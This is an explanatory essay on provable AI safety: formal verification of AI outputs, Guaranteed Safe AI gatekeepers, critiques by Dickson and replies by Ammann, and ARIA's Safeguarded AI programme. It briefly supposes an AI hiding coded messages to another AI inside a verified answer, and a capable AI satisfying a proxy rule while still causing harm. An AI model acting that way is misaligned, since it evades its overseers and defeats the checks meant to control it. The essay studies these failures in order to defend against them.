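Engineers can often verify a model's output without proving anything about the model. If a language model writes a program, they can prove that the program meets its specification, just as they would for one written by a person. AdaCore, which sells programming tools, describes a product that combines AI-written code with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification, in its November 2026 post *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs. Nobody can explain why its network suggests a particular step, but the proof checker Lean confirms that each step is valid.

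Some software goes further and prevents certain outputs. As a model writes, the software gives zero probability to any next word that would break a predefined grammar. This can guarantee that a refund form has a number in the "amount" field, but not that the number is correct.

Verifying the output still requires a correct specification, and people increasingly ask models to write that too. Suppose a model writes a specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers. The specification requires the result to be no smaller than either input, but omits the condition that it must equal one of them. A program that returns |a| + |b| would then pass, although it gives 5 for 3 and 2. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking that generated specifications have correct syntax, are consistent and can be satisfied by some program. This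 specification would pass all three checks. The paper also recommends comparing the specification with the original requirement, which could reveal the missing condition.

### A refund rule in logic

A company can use the same approach to control what a model does. For example, a shop that lets a language model handle refund requests might want to ensure that the model follows this policy: "We refund faulty items and unopened items returned within 30 days of delivery."

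1. Someone, or another model, translates the policy into a logical formula.
2. For each request, a model extracts the facts: whether the item is faulty (F), whether it is unopened (U), and how many days have passed since delivery (d).
3. A solver works out whether the formula allows a refund for those facts.
4. The payment software pays only if it does.

Engineers can prove that the payment software pays only if the formula is true, whatever the model writes. A customer who persuades the model that an opened, working kettle deserves a refund will still not get one, provided the recorded facts are correct.

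The policy, however, has two readings. The 30-day limit might apply only to unopened items, or to faulty ones as well:

- Reading A: F or (U and d ≤ 30)
- Reading B: (F or U) and d ≤ 30

Suppose the shop meant A, but the translation produced B.

| Request | What the shop meant (A) | What the software does (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened, day 20 | refund | refund |
| Unopened, day 45 | refuse | refuse |
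| Opened and working, day 20 | refuse | refuse |
| Faulty, day 20 | refund | refund |
| Faulty, day 45 | refund | refuse |

The first four requests would not reveal the error. The proof would not reveal it either, because the software follows formula B perfectly. Software that engineers had proved correct would refuse a refund to a customer whose kettle fails on day 45.

The shop can reduce this risk by having several people or models translate the policy independently. A solver can then search for a request on which the translations disagree. Here it would find that A and B differ only for faulty items returned after 30 days, which a manager could quickly settle. But if every translator makes the same mistake, the solver will not detect it.

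The facts given to the solver can also be wrong. If a customer complains that a kettle "takes ages to boil", a model has to classify the kettle as faulty or not, and the solver uses that answer without checking it, just as the dosing network used the laboratory's measurement.

The guarantee also covers only payments, but a chatbot can cause harm through what it tells customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A check on payments would not have stopped the chatbot from giving that advice.

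To prevent such mistakes, a company has to check the chatbot's statements as well. Since August 2025, Amazon has sold a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. It translates a company's policy into logic and tests a model's answers against it, which requires translating the answers from ordinary language too. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 answers a day would get the wrong verdict on about 100 of them.

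## Proposals for AI with proven safety guarantees

A shop can put a provably correct payment check between a language model and the shop's bank account. Some researchers want similar protection against AI systems that could design a virus or run a power grid. A computer would have to check a proof that an action is safe before the action takes effect. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this the only path to AI that people can control. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a more general version and treat it as one part of a wider research effort.

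Both papers propose that engineers specify the harm that the AI must not cause, so nobody has to specify the task that it has learned.

### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a proof checker of about 300 lines of code. Someone who has read and understood that code can accept any proof that passes, however long. Even an untrustworthy AI can write the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one.

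The plan has five steps:

1. A neural network learns to do a task.
2. An AI turns what the network has learned into ordinary code. The network might write this code itself, or a second AI might work it out from the network's weights.
3. People write the specification, with AI helping them to notice omissions.
4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification and attaches the proof.
5. The hardware checks the proof and runs the code only if it is valid.

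Computer scientists use the term "proof-carrying code" for a program with a proof of its safety attached. George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s for much simpler properties. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to drones, laboratory machines and the chips that run AI. Some of these chips would also need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep working, so a regulator could shut down an AI by withholding the tokens.

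The second step is the most speculative. Researchers have worked out how some very small transformers compute their answers, but nobody has turned a large language model into readable code. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough to guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that because a computer has a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument is sound for an exact description of a finite computer, but the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find, and the theorem doesn't help decide which property to prove.

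### A world model, a specification of harm and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require anyone to turn the network into code. They would leave the AI as it is and check what it proposes to do, using three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

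Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical store, which must never be hotter than 50°C. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by between 1 and 3 degrees, and the thermometer may be wrong by up to 2 degrees. The thermometer reads 30 and the AI requests five minutes of heating. In the worst case, the store is really at 32 degrees and warms by 15 to reach 47, so the verifier allows the request. If the AI requests seven minutes, the worst case is 32 + 21 = 53, and the verifier rejects it. Seven minutes might have been safe, because the heater may usually add only 1 degree a minute, but the verifier blocks some safe actions so that it never allows a dangerous one.

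Engineers can write this specification without knowing how the AI chooses its heating times or what would count as a good choice. The shields for taxiing aircraft work similarly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can formalise safety for a whole self-driving car even where they cannot formalise correct object detection.

Harm is usually harder to define than a physical quantity such as temperature. A specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. People also disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead prohibit something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a capable AI may find actions that comply with that rule and still hurt someone.

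They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | An intermediate level | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | none | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is necessary |
| Safety specification (0–7) | none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | everything that people might want, in every context |
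| Verifier (0–10) | no numerical guarantee | 5: an automated search for failures that uses the system's internal states | a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For specifications, the ten ACAS Xu properties would be at level 3 and a language model that grades answers against written rules would be at level 2. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

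Even a perfect verifier establishes only a conditional claim: if the world model is right and the specification captures the harm, the AI's outputs will not cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues show how much depends on the first condition. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a valid proof is safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

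If ε is one in 1,000, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake. Raising the guarantee to 99% would require an ε of about one in 100,000.

### Proofs about models and physical machines

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), lists five reasons not to expect proven safety guarantees against the most serious threats in the near term. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers each of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

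Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, while AI systems act in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This proved that certain bugs could not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects guarantees for AI to be similarly limited, covering only rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

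Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The heater model gives a range of temperatures, and the guarantee holds if the true temperature stays inside that range. A run-time monitor can detect readings outside the range and switch to a backup controller. With a good backup, a guarantee over a few steps is enough, because the verifier only has to show that those steps leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. As with the taxiing aircraft, this works only where a safe backup exists.

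Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objects in a comment on Dickson's post that the approach relies instead on a measurable level of risk, and that the specification can include probabilities. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows a limit on the chance of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro make a more absolute claim, that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible". That is true in mathematics, but a physical device can do things that its mathematical description rules out.

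Computer scientists were arguing about program proofs long before anyone proposed them for AI. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. They expected nobody to read proofs about programs, which are long and tedious. Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's response, blames their paper for setting computer science back decades. Small proof checkers answer the 1979 paper's main complaint well, because people no longer have to read the proof, but people still have to read the specification themselves.

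Fetzer's objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) is harder to answer. He distinguished a program as text from the same program as a cause of what a machine does. Logic can prove that the text has a property, but only observation can show whether a particular chip will carry out the text correctly, because that is a question about physics.

Experience since then supports both sides. The US military's HACMS programme put formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter that carries people. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers. However, Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same row of memory so often that bits in the neighbouring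 row change. The proof assumed that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Proofs about software are therefore valuable, but attackers can still look for a false assumption about the machine.

### The DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser is a laboratory machine that builds DNA from a sequence of letters. An AI that could design a dangerous virus would need a synthesiser, or a person with access to one, to make it. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesisers to operate only with a proof of safety, and want AI systems to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans".

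Dickson argues that the most serious threats, such as a new virus, are too complex to model. To predict exactly what the virus would do to someone, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and estimates that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

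One reader of Dickson's post objected that the proposals were narrower than this, quoting Dalrymple and colleagues on synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Omohundro later wrote that the 2023 paper had assumed a list of permitted sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and had never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe. But the paper does not mention such a list where it demands designs that are safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a much broader example, in which an AI verifies for any given sequence that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson therefore described the broad proposals fairly, but the post's objection does not rule out the narrow ones.

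Ammann suggests a rule between the two. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect someone. A computer could check every protein that the sequence codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires simulating a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too.

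The four rules differ greatly in how hard they are to write and in what they would prevent:

| What the machine may make | Source | Can engineers write the rule now? | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sequences on an approved list | Omohundro | Yes | The board may approve a dangerous sequence by mistake. Research on new sequences has to wait for approval. |
| Anything except certain pathogens | Dalrymple and colleagues | Yes, once they decide how close a match counts | A new pathogen is not on the list. |
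| Nothing that could let a virus into a human cell | Ammann | No. They cannot yet predict all the protein interactions reliably. | The sequence may code for a toxin, or for a virus that destroys crops. |
| Nothing harmful to people | Tegmark and Omohundro; Dalrymple and colleagues | No | The biology behind the definition may be wrong. |

Engineers can write the first two rules because biologists, not the machine, decide which sequences are dangerous. A proof would show that the machine follows the biologists' list, which is useful if an AI or a criminal is trying to get around it, but the proof would add nothing to what biologists know about the sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model and a specification move the problem elsewhere, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

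### Unknown starting conditions

A model also needs data about the present state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough. Google researchers spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct errors in the map by hand.

Ammann answers that only exact predictions would require complete data. The heater's true starting temperature is unknown, so the verifier assumes the worst value consistent with the thermometer reading.

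This works when small uncertainties stay small, but in some systems they grow quickly. If a one-millimetre error doubles every second, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds, and the model can no longer rule anything out. Similarly, in traffic, if the world model allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, a crash is always possible and the verifier would never let the car move. If the model assumes that they drive sensibly, the guarantee fails when one doesn't.

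Ammann accepts much of this, and thinks the approach suits subjects that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. One critic, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, replied that supporters cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible. The critic also called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was recent and several funded projects were under way.

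### Whether the proof describes this machine

Dickson asks how a buyer who receives a valid proof that a synthesiser cannot make smallpox would know that the proof describes the machine in the laboratory. The circuit board might differ from the design, or someone might have added a backdoor. Checking could mean taking the machine apart. A chatbot is even harder to check, because its users cannot inspect the computer that runs it. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need continuous, intensive inspections.

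Ammann proposes that the hardware identify itself with a cryptographic signature. A secure chip could sign a statement of which program it is running, and anyone could check the signature. Tegmark and Omohundro would add sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys, so that a modified machine could no longer sign. These measures would make fraud much harder, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory that made the chip, and the sensors would have to detect every practical kind of tampering.

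### What AI-written proofs change

Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, but saw little evidence that it would transform the work of writing the model and the specification, which must come before a proof. Dickson thought major help with that work would come, if at all, only from AI far more capable than people, and that by then it would be too late to use it for safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested in 2023 that AI might soon overtake people at proving theorems. AI has since become extremely good at proofs, which supports their suggestion. Ammann reported in 2025 that success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems for testing automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major open problems.

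People had already written precise statements of all these problems, so skill at solving them is weak evidence that AI can write a good model or specification.

Better proofs do not answer Dickson's point about models either. Suppose someone proves that a set of equations for water flow can produce an infinite speed. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so even if the proof is sound, the equations must stop describing the water before that point.

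Faster proof makes some specifications easier to improve. An AI can draft a formal rule from an English sentence, try to prove its consequences, and show people any that look wrong. It can also search for cases on which two drafts disagree. Engineers learned that the second ACAS Xu property was too strict only because a solver found violations that they judged harmless. If each check takes seconds, engineers can test many more drafts.

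This depends on people being able to recognise a bad case when they see one. A manager knows that a customer with a broken kettle should get a refund. A biologist shown a DNA sequence that a draft rule would permit may have no idea whether it is dangerous. An AI could offer an opinion, but the guarantee would then depend on the AI being right about biology, and the proof was supposed to remove that dependence. Easier proof therefore helps greatly to make a specification precise and consistent, but helps much less where nobody knows the right answer. Dickson's objection still holds for biology, although it has become much weaker for software.

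Old software can sometimes serve as a specification too. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that translates a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. The AI has to prove that the new program does the same as the old one, so nobody has to describe the program's purpose. But a faithful translation also preserves the old program's mistakes. To avoid this, someone has to decide which behaviours were intended, which again means writing a specification.

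A dangerous AI might also meet the specification but hide something harmful in its answer, such as a coded message to another AI. Ammann proposes asking for a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then give only that answer or none, so it can communicate at most one bit of information. This would work for a question such as "what is the smallest prime above a million?", but not directly for most programming tasks, because people can write the same program in many ways. For these, Ammann would limit the AI's freedom to choose between correct answers.

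### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has run since 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks every action against a specification.

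Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised plan, drops the machine-learning part and the emphasis on international agreement. The programme had set aside £18 million to train AI models for this kind of work, but AI was improving faster than the planners expected, so they moved the money to tools that any capable AI could use. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will concentrate on making society more resilient to attacks and accidents, starting with cybersecurity.

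Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because the system is already made of symbols and some of the specifications are short. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is that nobody should be able to get into a computer without valid credentials. Even this specification needs validation, since it would let in a thief with a stolen password. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of whether formal methods could secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

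The new tools are for large groups of AI agents that write programs, models and proofs together. A shared database would accept a claim only with a valid proof, so an agent could build on another's work without trusting it. People could not read everything the agents produce, but with a reliable checker they would not need to. However, if the specification omits a condition, the agents can produce a large amount of code that meets it and still does the wrong thing. Ammann therefore writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the programme is funding ways for people to write and inspect them.

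Some of that work is political. A specification for a power grid might allow a one in 10,000 chance of a blackout each year, but no proof can show whether that is low enough. The programme is funding research on how the people affected could deliberate about such limits and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. Ammann also lists Dickson's question about matching a proof to a particular machine among the problems that still need work.
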